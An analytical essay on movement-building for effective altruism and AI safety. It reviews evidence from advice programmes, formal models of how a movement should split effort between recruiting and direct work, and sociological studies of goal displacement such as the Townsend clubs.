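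This is the best evidence here that the feedback argument is too pessimistic. The staff examined a rising proxy, decided it was misleading them, and accepted weaker results on it. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, from early 2026, reports slower subscriber growth and fewer website visits as a result. However, the correction took two and a half years, and it was based on who the adverts attracted, not on what those people did later.

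Employers can also give feedback, since they meet candidates within weeks and have less reason than grateful students to judge a programme generously. In the same update, 80,000 Hours describes a survey of 91 organisations that recruit through its job board. It learned of about 181 new placements, and that the board had supplied about 21% of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. It also found that the number of weaker applicants from the board had grown since 2024.

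80,000 Hours has also had clear feedback on its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of candidates. It paused an earlier version in 2021 after initial data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising, and restarted it in 2023 when there were more suitable jobs. By mid-2025 staff had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one in 20. In August 2026 80,000 Hours was advertising for someone to improve its candidate database, because roughly half the people eventually hired for the jobs it searched for had never been in it.

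80,000 Hours (2026) describes its central impact evaluation as a feedback loop for improving its products and answering strategic questions. That description now seems fair for the step from advice to job. An employer can say that a candidate was good, but can only guess how much worse the runner-up would have been, and is unlikely to be neutral about whether the job was worth filling.

### Two kinds of randomised trial

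Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal welfare, has tested its careers advice, as the feedback argument implies such groups should. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports two randomised trials, both registered in advance. One tested a careers call of about an hour, similar to those given by 80,000 Hours and by organisers of local effective altruism groups. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks that ended with help making a career plan.

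The organisation read the results as tentative evidence that both services helped, but warned of methodological difficulties. A commenter who had discussed the work with it was not sure that either service had been shown to have any effect, because dropout rates differed between the groups. Suppose 100 people get a call and 100 don't, and 20 in each group change careers, so the call has no effect. If everyone in the second group answers the follow-up survey, but 40 people who got a call and changed nothing are too embarrassed to reply, the measured rate of change will be 33% among those who got a call and 20% among the rest. A trial that randomises who gets advice therefore also needs follow-up answers from people who lost interest.

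Economists have run a similar trial outside the movement. In *Meet your future*, Alfonsi, Namubiru and Spaziani (2024) tested a programme that gave students mentors as they entered the labour market. The programme improved the students' careers for up to a year after graduation. From surveys and transcripts of the calls, the researchers found that mentors helped by encouraging the students and telling them about entry-level jobs, while referrals to employers played little part. As a result, the students lowered the wage they would accept and turned down fewer offers.

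Field-builders would gain a lot from similar evidence about which part of a programme produces its effect. But the mentoring trial had an easier outcome to measure, because almost every graduate wants a job and the researchers didn't have to decide which jobs were good for the world.

### Models in place of results

An organisation whose results are slow or invisible can at least write down how it expects its work to help, so that other people can check the steps. Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, complained in *Meta-EA Needs Models* that movement-builders mostly hadn't done this. GiveWell's calculations are complicated, but a reader can inspect its model and estimates. Xu thought people comparing meta work were in effect giving one option "12 goodness" and another "10 goodness" just by looking at them.

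Xu's main example is whether movement-building brings in people who would never have come or only makes others arrive sooner. The answer could change the years of work gained from each person by a factor of 10 to 50, and Xu thought the movement had made very little progress on finding out which. The accounts Bergal collected include both kinds of people. Xu suspected that the start-up investor Paul Graham would turn down a movement-building plan because it was too vague to judge. Xu thought AI safety itself was not much better at giving concrete answers, but could at least break its big questions into smaller ones, while even the goal of meta work was unclear.

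The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models provide some of what Xu wanted. Each assumption in them is explicit, including how many people a programme affects, how able those people are and which topics they will work on. The Center used the models to evaluate field-building programmes for students and professionals. It also argued that they allow shorter feedback loops, because an organisation can collect data on these inputs far sooner than it can observe any effect on the risk of catastrophe.

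The models' estimates vary widely. They put the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers, at about five research-years per $1 million, and a social event at a machine learning conference, which cost only $5,200, at 29,000 per $1 million. With gaps that large, even crude data on participants could change a decision. But the ranking of student and professional programmes also depends on how much later research is worth compared with research now, which surveys of participants can't settle. At the Center's 20% annual discount, a year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a student halfway through a degree would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because it can use more advanced AI systems, would value a year of research now at less than a quarter of a year then.

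The models also rely on judgement about the value of the work itself. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts only benefits to technical research, so a participant who goes into policy adds nothing to the estimate, and the relevance assigned to each research topic reflects the Center's own views. A critic who thinks those topics are useless can set their relevance to zero, which makes the estimated benefit zero. This is still an improvement on "12 goodness", because the critic and the Center would know what they disagree about.

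Xu imagined that a movement-builder might answer that meta work has so many possible goals that any detailed agenda would be "shot to pieces within the week", and that explicit reasoning favours whatever is easy to calculate over the intuitions of people on the ground. On this view, it is better to watch the world, see which goals look achievable and do what is useful locally. This argument has some merit, and Xu did not rebut it, but called the issues tricky and hoped that people would gather more data. But someone who works this way depends on feedback even more than someone with a plan, and the first things an organiser sees are how many people came and how keen they were.

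## How much of a movement's resources should go to growth?

Todd thought a movement should put 10–20% of its resources into meta work, and Hurford put half of his own donations there. Both figures were guesses. Formal models can't give a better figure because nobody knows the right inputs, but they show which inputs matter. The simplest model also gives a reason to doubt that the best share is fixed.

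### A movement with a deadline

Suppose a movement's work ends *T* years from now. Until then, each member can either do direct work or recruit. A full-time recruiter brings in *g* new members a year, who are as able as she is and would not have joined otherwise. The goal is to do as many person-years of direct work as possible before the deadline.

With τ years left, a year of direct work produces one person-year. A year of recruiting brings in *g* people who can each work for about τ years, so it produces about *g* × τ person-years. Recruiting is better while *g* × τ is above 1, that is, while more than 1/*g* years remain. Early recruits would do even more by recruiting others first, but that doesn't change the stopping point. So the best plan is for everyone to recruit until 1/*g* years remain and then switch to direct work.

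If a recruiter finds one person every two years (*g* = 0.5) and ten years remain, the switch comes after eight years. By then each founding member has turned into e⁴, or about 55, members, who do 109 person-years of direct work in the last two years. A movement that always keeps a share *u* of its members on recruiting does

(1 − *u*) × (e^(*guT*) − 1) ÷ (*gu*)

person-years per founder. That comes to 22 if the share is a half, and to 13 if it is 15%, the middle of Todd's range. The best fixed share is about three-quarters, and even that produces only 28. With no recruiting, each founder does 10. If the deadline is only two years away, no recruiting pays, because a recruiter who needs two years to find someone finds her just as the work ends.

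Biologists studied this problem first. An annual plant, which dies when the season ends, can put its energy into leaves, which capture more energy, or into seeds. *Solving Singular Control Problems in Mathematical Biology, Using PASA* (2020) describes a model of this choice by King and Roughgarden, in which the best plan depends on the length of the season and the starting weights of the plant's two parts. Insect colonies that live for one summer face a similar choice between raising workers and raising the queens and males that will reproduce. Biologists call a schedule "bang-bang" if the colony raises only workers at first and then only queens and males. According to *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*, this schedule is best when productivity rises in proportion to colony size and the season's length varies little. If productivity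 doesn't rise in proportion to size, it may be best to raise both at once. The sharp switch in the movement model likewise depends on the assumption that the thousandth recruiter finds as many people as the first.

### Why 109 is too high

That assumption and others inflate the figure. Real movements run out of people to recruit, their recruits need training, and their members leave. The table adds these complications to the same example.

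| Assumptions (*g* = 0.5, *T* = 10) | Best plan, person-years per founder | No recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| No complications | 109 | 10 |
| Members leave at 10% a year | 45 | 6.3 |
| Recruits need a year of training | 35 | 10 |
| The movement can't exceed five members per founder | 34 | 10 |
| Members leave at 10% a year and recruits need a year of training | 15 | 6.3 |

None of these changes is extreme, but in the last row the advantage of recruiting falls from elevenfold to a little over twofold, and the switch comes three and a half years before the deadline instead of two. Only about 30% of Giving What We Can's pledgers still record donations after five years, a much faster loss than 10% a year. If members left at that rate and recruits needed a year of training, the best plan would produce 5.1 person-years, compared with 3.8 without recruiting. Recruiting would then have no advantage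 if *g* were below about 0.35.

The plan also requires thousands of people to change jobs at once. Kaufman doubted that a movement built for growth could make such a switch, and in this model a movement that fails to make it does no direct work. Slightly mistiming the switch matters much less. In the example without complications, switching a year early produces 99 person-years and switching a year late produces 90. An early deadline is a greater danger. If the movement plans for ten years and the deadline comes after eight, it will have done no direct work, while a movement that kept half its members on direct work would have done 13 person-years per founder.

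Suppose a movement has no fixed end date, but the risk that its work ends is always 10% a year. The expected time remaining is then always ten years, well above the two-year threshold, so recruiting always looks better than direct work. If the movement recruits for 20 years before it switches, it has about an 86% chance of achieving nothing, yet its expected output is about 30,000 person-years per founder, against 10 for a movement that starts direct work at once. Waiting longer raises the expected output further. This is a mathematical version of Hurford's axe, because anyone who maximises expected output in this model will keep recruiting forever. A limit on the movement's size removes the paradox, since there is no point in recruiting once nobody is left to recruit.

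Risk aversion can also justify hedging. King and Roughgarden, following an earlier model by Cohen, scored a plant by the expected logarithm of its seed yield because this reflects how fast its line multiplies over many seasons. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so on this measure no summer is long enough to make up for a season without seeds. But *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* shows that uncertainty about the length of the season does not necessarily make it best to raise workers and reproductives together. Natural selection has also had many summers to adjust the timing of the switch, while a movement facing a single deadline gets one attempt.

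### Haste and the S-curve

Matt Wage's *The haste consideration*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives the best-known argument for recruiting early. He thought that most people who were strategic about it could, in less than two years, persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to become an effective altruist. In the terms used above, his estimate means *g* is at least 0.5.

Wage then compared two lives. In one, a person does nothing altruistic for two years and spends the rest of her life improving the world. In the other, she spends those two years persuading someone who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic to devote their life to improving the world, then permanently gives up altruism herself. The second life does at least as much good as the first, because the recruit does everything she would have done. So her next two years are plausibly worth more than all her later years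 combined, and a career that begins with several years of study has a major hidden drawback.

Many readers objected that in the first life she might go on to recruit ten people. Wage answered that the recruit is by definition at least as good as she is, so the recruit would match that too. This is correct, but it makes the premise much harder to satisfy. The recruit must equal her in recruiting as well as in direct work, and must do so later, when the people easiest to persuade may already have joined. The argument also fails if the recruit would soon have joined anyway.

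An early reply to Wage objected that the argument suggests exponential growth, whereas most growth is logistic, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. In the reply's invented example, a quantity grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods. Starting at 2 instead of 1, so that everything happens one period sooner, raises the total over 23 periods from 884 to 933. That is an increase of 5.5%, although someone who saw only the first few periods would think the head start had doubled the result.

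The reply allowed for an exception if advanced AI arrives soon. In the same series, if everything ends after the fifth period, the total is 28 without the head start and 51 with it, a gain of 82%. Growing sooner helps most when the deadline arrives while the movement is still growing fast, but recruits also need enough time before the deadline to train and contribute. The case for recruiting is therefore strongest when the deadline is at an intermediate distance.

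### Awareness and inclination

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns the idea of moving a curve forward into a formula. It describes each person by their awareness (how much they know about a movement) and their inclination (how favourably they view it). A movement consists of people who are high on both. People who know a lot about it and dislike it become its opponents.

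He considered four ways in which growth could end. The movement may reach the size its task requires (saturation), or lose its appeal and shrink (collapse). Otherwise nearly everyone eventually hears of it, and either society stays divided about it (controversy) or supporting it becomes normal (acceptance). When the final size is fixed, as in saturation and acceptance, recruiting can only bring it about sooner, and

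benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained.

If a movement has 10,000 people, grows by 10 a day, and will level off at 100,000, someone who brings in 10 extra people moves the whole growth curve forward by a day. The gain is an extra day's work from each of the 90,000 people yet to join, or about 250 person-years, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work. With a ceiling of 20,000, each recruit is worth only about 2.5 years, and with a ceiling of 10 million, about 2,500 years.

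Cotton-Barratt remarked that 25 years seems reasonable for one person, but that this is a coincidence of the numbers. By the same formula, if the movement grew by one person a day instead of ten, an extra recruit would move the curve forward ten times as far and be worth 250 years. Taken literally, this means a movement that struggles to attract anyone has the most to gain from recruiting. The calculation goes wrong because it keeps the ceiling at 100,000, when slow growth is usually a sign that the ceiling is lower than people hoped.

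Another assumption is that members drive the growth. Cotton-Barratt warned that if growth comes from new technology, political events or a neighbouring movement, an extra recruit today may matter much less in the long run. AI safety has probably had help from all three. A student who would have become worried about AI anyway after using it at work doesn't need a recruiter, and neither do the friends she persuades. Cotton-Barratt also noted that programmes rarely advance every stage of recruitment at once. Persuading ten near-members to fill in a form adds members but shrinks the pool of people about to join, and he thought such gains might need to be discounted by up to a factor of ten.

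The model's results change more when recruiting can affect the ceiling on a movement's size. Suppose a movement of 10,000 is heading for a million, and a controversial stunt would attract 300 people but put off 1% of those who might ever join. The stunt would be a net loss in the long run, even though 1% of the movement's current size is only 100 people. It would bring growth forward by a month, which is worth about 80,000 person-years, but it would also lower the ceiling by 10,000, which loses 200,000 person-years over twenty years at the plateau. For this reason Cotton-Barratt preferred work that improves people's opinion of a movement to publicity that only spreads its name, at least where the movement will remain controversial. In another of his examples, lowering how favourable people must be before they join from 3.8 to 3.7 standard deviations above average adds 35,000 people to a movement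 of 72,000.

Cotton-Barratt applied the model to effective altruism and estimated that a new member was worth about $300,000 of direct work, after several rough discounts. Most of the uncertainty came from how large the movement would eventually become. He thought there was a one-in-ten chance that it would level off at $250 million of direct work a year or less, and the same chance that it would reach $50 billion or more. Before the last discounts, a new member was worth about $17,000 in the small case and $3.4 million in the large one. He admitted that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but said he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

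In a November 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added a cost he had left out. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and extra work on the same problem brings diminishing returns, so a movement twice the size may be worth much less than twice as much. If a movement's output grew with the square root of its size, a recruit in the example with a ceiling of 100,000 would be worth about 6 years of an average current member's work instead of 25. Because people also differ in how much they can contribute, he concluded that the ideal might be to include as many as possible of those who are very well placed to help, but not so many others that they get in the way. For some problems, that means a small community. He thought this cost had been easy to miss because his main example was global poverty, where more supporters help even when a movement is already large.

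### When direct work brings in recruits

So far, direct work and recruiting have competed for the same people. Hurford thought good direct work was one of the best ways to grow, and Cotton-Barratt partly agreed. He thought direct work was usually an inefficient way to recruit but could become the most effective one if a movement did too little of it. In 2015 he thought this was happening in existential risk, where a shortage of credible work that newcomers could see was holding back interest, whereas aid for the global poor already had well-tested methods.

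The deadline model can include this by making a recruiter's success depend on the share of members doing direct work. Suppose a recruiter finds one person every two years when half the members do direct work, and nobody when all of them recruit. The best plan over ten years then starts with about 48% of members recruiting. That share is still about 40% with four years left, falls to 25% with two years left, and reaches zero a year before the deadline. Under this plan, each founder accounts for 29 person-years of direct work, compared with 22 if the movement keeps an even split between recruiting and direct work throughout.

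This version comes close to Hurford's 50:50 rule, at least until the last few years, and never requires the sudden switch that Kaufman thought impossible. A commenter on Wage's essay reached a similar number without a model, guessing that a movement would persuade more people if it spent perhaps half its time on direct work. The exact shares depend on the model's link between direct work and recruiting, which is invented. If recruits care only whether a movement does some direct work, not how much, a few visible projects would be enough and most members could recruit.

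### A movement with money

Real movements also have money, which they can invest or use to pay people. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) works out how a movement should divide its money and its members' time over an unlimited future. Members can do direct work, recruit, or earn money to donate. The movement can spend money on direct work or recruiting, save it, or, in one version of the model, use it to hire outsiders. The results depend largely on five quantities. The sample values come from an earlier draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2021).

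| Symbol | Meaning | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Yearly return on invested money | 6% |
| δ | Yearly discount on the future, including the risk of catastrophe, losing the money or drifting from the movement's values | 0.5% |
| γ | Yearly growth in what a worker can produce | 3% |
| η | How quickly extra direct work loses value as the total grows | 1.1 |
| *d* | Share of members who leave or die each year | 5% |

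The main results apply only to a "patient" movement. Saving money for a year earns *r*, but the movement discounts next year by δ. Next year's workers will also produce γ more, so extra work will be less urgent by about γη. A movement is patient if *r* is greater than these two losses combined, or equivalently if δ is less than *r* − γη. With the sample values, *r* − γη is 2.7%, well above the discount of 0.5%. A 3% yearly risk of catastrophe would raise the discount above 2.7%, making the same movement impatient, and the results below would not apply to it. Many people in AI safety think the risk is at least that high.

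In a patient movement, the number of members eventually settles at a constant, and so do the shares of members who do direct work and who recruit. But spending on direct work and spending on recruiting both keep growing exponentially, almost always at different rates, so nearly all of the money eventually goes to whichever grows faster. Sempere and Trammell call the outcome "single-minded" if that is direct work and "Ponzi-esque" if it is recruiting. The Ponzi-esque outcome happens when people are much scarcer than money, and the best way to get more people doing direct work is to spend almost everything on finding them.

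The Ponzi-esque state differs from Club Club because a constant share of the members still does direct work, and only the money goes almost entirely to recruiting. A critic who looked at such a movement's accounts would think it had fallen into the meta trap, but might not think so after asking how its members spend their time. A movement can also take a very long time to reach this state. If spending on recruiting grows by 6% a year and spending on direct work by 5%, a movement that starts with an even split will still spend 28% of its money on direct work a century later.

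Whether a movement settles at a constant size depends on how recruiting works, as Sempere explained in the discussion of the paper. A movement that loses a fixed percentage of its members each year must replace more people as it grows. In a simple version of the model, where the number of recruits a year rises only with the logarithm of the membership and 5% of members leave each year, the movement settles at about 90 members, however much it spends. If more money can always buy more recruits, the movement can grow without limit. Sempere thought the assumption of steeply diminishing returns was reasonable, but said that evidence or historical case studies could overturn it.

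The earlier draft shows how much such choices matter. In March 2021, Sempere found that money and members' time should each go almost entirely to recruiting or almost entirely to direct work. By November, this result applied only to money. The draft also suggests that the exact plan may matter less to a movement with unlimited time than to one with a deadline. In its worked example, the movement grows by about 3.0% a year under the best plan and by 2.7% under a rule of thumb that splits members evenly between the two kinds of work.

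One reader objected that money leaves movements too, since donors lose interest and foundations change their aims. Trammell replied that this amounts to a lower *r*, which makes a movement more likely to count as impatient. With the sample values, losing 3% of the money each year is enough to make *r* − γη negative, so no movement with a positive discount rate is patient. Another reader pointed out that the model leaves out any effect of direct work on recruiting. Trammell agreed that this effect might be important. Sempere could imagine versions of the model in which it changed the conclusions but thought this fairly unlikely, partly because he didn't expect recruits to be much more impressed by a movement that did twice as much good.

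The model does not show whether a movement that starts recruiting late can catch up by spending money. *movement building and investing to give later* describes a small model of longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. In it, money can turn people into longtermists only if they are already open to the idea, and the number who become open each year is proportional to the number of existing longtermists. A movement that saves all its money and recruits late may then have more than it can usefully spend, because too few people have become open to the idea through a longtermist friend. In the first version, the best plan alternated between saving and spending. Michael Dickens, who writes about when donors should give, pointed out that this was because the movement had to either save or spend everything each year. He believed that if it could do some of each, it would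 do best by spending a fixed proportion of its income every year.

### Models with AI in them

Assuming an unlimited future suits AI safety poorly, because the field expects AI to change everything. A 2022 model of AI safety funding instead assigned a probability to each possible arrival date of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. It treated all the funders as one and estimated that they should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, depending on the assumptions used. They were spending at most about 3%. A second version came closer to the choice between growth and direct work. In it, the field builds up skills, people and trust, then uses them up on immediately useful work. Under this version, the field should at first use up no more than about 3% of this stock a year if the median arrival date was 2040 or 2050, and between 5%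 and 10% if it was 2030.

Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track but that its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the relative value of spending after a clear warning that such AI was near, rather than before it, seemed to depend on whether the model's unit was dollars or millions of dollars. The modellers replied that their main results assumed no spending after a warning. He also doubted that one can always treat the field's funders as a single actor, because a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond. A commenter found it odd that in the second version the heaviest use of the stock began after the most likely arrival date. The modellers attributed this to the field growing faster than the chance of an arrival was falling, but a movement that follows this plan will probably still be preparing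 when such AI arrives.

More recent work has mostly not produced new formulas. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year and considers it not implausible that a similar pace will continue. Growth at that pace from January 2026, when the note came out, would multiply the community's resources by 1.2 to 1.6 by the end of 2027, by 2.6 to 9 by the end of 2035, and by 7 to 87 by the end of 2045. On the longest timeline, the difference between 10% and 25% annual growth changes the result more than tenfold.

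Forethought concludes that outreach to school and university students is worth much less if the date is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045. People who already know the field and can do direct work immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, and funders on somewhat longer ones, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. The deadline model leads to similar conclusions. If a movement in December 2026 expects its work to end in a year, and each recruit takes two years of effort, it should stop recruiting. With a deadline at the end of 2035, it should keep recruiting until the end of 2033, or until the middle of 2032 if members leave at 10% a year and recruits need a year of training.

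Forethought points out that if there are many years left, governments and other philanthropists will also have time to take up the problem, so the extra people a movement recruits may find the best opportunities already taken. A long horizon therefore gives a movement more time to grow but makes its eventual size less important. The growth models leave this out. So did the 2022 funding model, whose makers thought that omitting other people's research was probably its biggest weakness.

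Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, from October 2025, describes a tool that divides a budget among five imaginary projects, including campus groups and an AI safety fellowship, by having delegates with different views on strategy bargain or vote. Some delegates want a mass movement, while others want a small number of committed people working on AI. The tool assumes that the projects are all about the same scale. Rethink Priorities calls this assumption unrealistic, and the results are quite sensitive to it. The organization also says it lacks reliable data on how well such projects attract members and how far those members share the movement's values, and it doesn't endorse the tool's conclusions.

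### The inputs that decide the answer

Ten years after Cotton-Barratt listed the numbers he needed, Rethink Priorities still lacked some of them. Which numbers matter most depends on how soon one expects the decisive period to come. Someone who expects it within two or three years mainly needs to know how long it takes to find and train a recruit. Someone planning over decades needs to know how large the movement can get, how long members stay and whether direct work draws others in.

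Every version of the model depends on how many extra people a recruiter finds, and existing estimates of that number are very rough. If BlueDot Impact's courses had the 10% effect that 80,000 Hours assumed, seven staff working for five years would each have brought in almost three people a year. With a 1% effect, each would have brought in about 0.3 a year. In the deadline model, the movement should switch to direct work four months before the deadline in the first case and three and a half years before it in the second.

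Retention has the best data of any input, but they cover Giving What We Can's donors, and nobody has followed a comparable group of safety researchers. The 5% yearly loss in Sempere's draft was a sample value. The indications of training time are only rough, ranging from Bergal's one year or less to the two to four years in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey.

GiveWell's history suggests that good work attracts supporters, but no one has estimated how many recruits a movement gains by moving another tenth of its people into direct work. A movement's eventual size is even harder to estimate, though the market research Cotton-Barratt suggested could at least show how many people find the ideas appealing. The deadline has to be forecast, and recruiters can do little about it except plan for several possible dates. They have much more influence over how many people they bring in, which a large programme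 could begin to measure by selecting its next intake by lottery.

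## Do organisations come to serve their own survival?

Kaufman's doubt about the switch from recruiting to direct work has a counterpart in sociology. Long before effective altruism existed, sociologists were studying goal displacement, in which an organisation's means or its own survival replaces the purpose its founders gave it.

An organisation can't literally care about surviving. Tolbert and Hiatt point out in *On Organizations and Oligarchies* that recent research tends to treat an organisation as if it were one person with one aim. Older theories start with the separate motives of officials, members and donors, and explain how an organisation can drift from its purpose without anyone in it deciding that it should.

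### How means become ends

Robert Michels gave the classic account in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because they were committed to equality. He thought that if a few leaders came to dominate even these parties, the same would happen in any organisation.

He argues that a party with hundreds of thousands of members can't settle everything at meetings, so it hires officials. They learn to negotiate, edit newspapers and manage funds, and the members, most of whom rarely attend meetings, come to depend on them. The officials also come to depend on the party. Many were once manual workers and can't easily return to that work after ten years at a desk. If the government banned the party, they would lose their income and standing. So they have a reason to avoid anything that might provoke a ban, including some of what a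 revolutionary party exists to do.

Michels called the rule of the few the "iron law of oligarchy". Miński (2017), in *Robert Michels jako prekursor socjologii organizacji*, notes that Polish scholars tend to know Michels only for this law, whereas American scholars credit him with discovering goal displacement. Oligarchy need not involve goal displacement, since a few leaders can run an organisation without consulting anyone and still pursue its cause.

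The Social Democrats kept growing while, in Michels's account, they became more cautious. By 1912 they were the largest party in the German parliament. In August 1914, after years of campaigning against militarism, their deputies voted to fund the war. The vote fits Michels's argument, and many readers have taken it as proof that he was right. But plenty of ordinary members also supported the war, so leaders who followed their members might have voted the same way.

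Goal displacement can happen without self-interest. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Robert Merton traced it to training. An office needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so it teaches them to value the rules for their own sake, and they keep following the rules even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose. In his example, American officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, because he had not lived in the United States continuously for five years, although he had been away on an American ship, working for an American expedition. A student group that puts every newcomer through the same eight-week reading course, even those ready to start research, makes a similar mistake, and its organiser gains nothing by it.

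Keith Warner and Eugene Havens, in *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* (1968), explained why some organisations are more prone to this than others. If an aim is vague, such as a better community, nobody can say what would count as progress or what to do next. Staff still need work to do and results to report, so they turn to membership, income and attendance, which are easy to count but mostly concern the organisation's upkeep. They can go on sincerely professing the original aim, because no result could prove them wrong.

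### When drift is likely

In *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash denied that Michels had found a law. Garner (Ash's later name) and Zald describe the article's origins in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (2012). Zald's seminar had discussed how organisations could also split, merge, disappear, become more radical or develop internal democracy.

Zald and Ash expected Michels's pattern mainly in what they called becalmed organisations, which have found a secure niche but stopped growing, and whose members no longer expect to win soon. Organisations that demand a lot of their members should resist the pattern better. Apathy can also have the opposite effect, because leaders who are more radical than their members can become more radical still when those members stay at home. Staff in movement-building usually care more about the cause than people at a first meeting do,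 so a passive membership is probably not the main danger for movement-building groups.

They also considered what happens after an organisation succeeds. Organisations with specific goals are more likely to close than those with broad goals, and organisations set up by others are more likely to close than those with their own supporters. A fellowship meant to staff one new institute could close once the posts are filled, but "building the field" is a broad goal with no clear end point.

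### Organisations that outsiders pay for

Michels's officials at least answered to members who paid dues. In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) described the professional movement organisation, an increasingly common type whose leaders do not. Full-time staff lead it, much of its money comes from outside the group it claims to represent, and its members, if it has any, may do little more than lend their names. The type was not new, since reform organisations in the early twentieth century had often consisted of wealthy patrons and a small paid staff, but foundations, churches and appeals by post had made it easier to sustain.

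McCarthy and Zald expected an organisation funded by people other than its beneficiaries to be more likely to outlive the grievance behind it. People who pay for a campaign on their own behalf can stop once they have what they want, while distant donors may not notice that the work is finished or that it never began. The economist Gordon Tullock had argued more harshly that a charity for starving children mainly needs before-and-after photographs, which could be taken in a New York studio, and that it feeds children only to stay credible. McCarthy and Zald called this cynical but accepted its underlying point, that a charity that helps one group with another's money ultimately depends on its donors.

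That dependence isn't always harmful. The NAACP and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, two civil rights organisations with close ties to Jewish donors, responded to charges of antisemitism to protect those ties. The Congress of Racial Equality, which wanted to be more militant, was more willing to appeal to its mass base.

A campaign can also help people who did not start it. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) describes how older Americans came to lobby for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. The bill was already before Congress, and the American Medical Association had claimed that old people were not complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, then organised them. Congress passed Medicare in 1965.

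McCarthy and Zald admitted that much of their 1973 argument was inferential and speculative. Other sociologists' first-hand studies of two organisations give a better idea of how drift happens.

### The Townsend clubs

Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, wanted the government to pay every American who retired at 60 a pension of $150 a month, later $200. They would have to spend it within 30 days, and a national sales tax would cover the cost. Townsend meant the plan to relieve old people's poverty and end the Depression. History News Network attributes part of its appeal to this dual aim, which let members of his movement see themselves as helping the nation while they asked it for money.

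The movement opened its first headquarters on New Year's Day 1934. According to *Townsend Plan*, an encyclopedia article, it had more than a thousand clubs within a year, and by 1936 it claimed over three and a half million members and had more than twenty million signatures on its petitions. Another encyclopedia article, *Townsend Clubs*, gives a peak of five million members, also the movement's own figure.

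Then it lost ground for several reasons. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, which met part of the demand but with far smaller sums. Members quarrelled over whom to support for president in 1936. During the war, Time reported that up to 40% of club members in Long Beach and San Diego had gone back to work as salesmen, plant guards and packers.

In 1955, the sociologist Sheldon Messinger published a study of what remained of the pension movement. He wrote that it was well known that a movement's organisations may stay intact long after the movement has lost its impetus, but that few people had looked at how they adapt. He concluded that this organisation's leaders and members had turned from carrying out the pension plan to keeping the organisation going, even if that meant sacrificing its mission.

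Sklair's (1965) thesis on how voluntary associations change, *Participation and Movement Orientation*, summarises evidence that the leaders had become preoccupied with holding the organisation together and raised money mainly by selling consumer goods. Club meetings had become social gatherings with little political content. In 1953 a Californian club declined to re-elect a president who was vocal about the movement's ideas, which Sklair takes as strong evidence that members now came to socialise.

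Each change could have looked sensible when it was made. Selling goods to pay for a lobbyist is ordinary fundraising, and a pleasant evening keeps people coming until the next campaign. No one needed to propose giving up the pension plan. An organiser who watched only sales and attendance might have thought the clubs were coping well.

On a more generous reading, someone might reasonably have kept the clubs alive through the 1940s in case Townsend's plan got another chance. He was still advocating it in his 1943 autobiography, and he had reason to. The Social Security Administration's *Excerpts From Francis Townsend's Autobiography* explains that the programme's early benefits were small and went to few people, and that it overtook ordinary welfare payments only after Congress amended the law in 1950. Waiting has worked for other movements. Verta Taylor's *Social Movement Continuity* (1989)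 describes how the National Woman's Party kept a small group of American feminists together from 1945 until the movement revived in the 1960s. But keeping an organisation alive is useful only if its members still want the original goal when the chance comes, and the members of the club that dropped its political president apparently didn't.

The Townsend organisation is an imperfect match for the meta trap. It came to focus on its own survival while it was shrinking, whereas Hurford feared a movement that keeps growing and does nothing else. Michels's Social Democrats are closer to what Hurford feared, though the evidence about their motives is weaker.

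### The polio foundation

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, in 1938. Its volunteers raised money to fight polio, and the foundation paid for the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955, the head of a trial on more than 1.8 million children declared the vaccine "safe, effective and potent" (National Geographic, 2015). Doctors began vaccinating within days.

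David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied the foundation's volunteers during these years and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. He sorted a sample of 234 by how they came to join. In Sklair's summary, 12% were humanitarians, 18% were "polio veterans" with experience of the disease, 28% were good citizens who felt they owed something to their community, and 42% were joiners, who took part largely because they enjoyed it.

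The joiners collected dimes like everyone else, and the dimes paid for a vaccine, so the 42% is less alarming than it may look to anyone worried about Club Club. Their work for the foundation produced results whether or not they cared about polio. The Townsend clubs no longer had such work to offer their members once they stopped campaigning.

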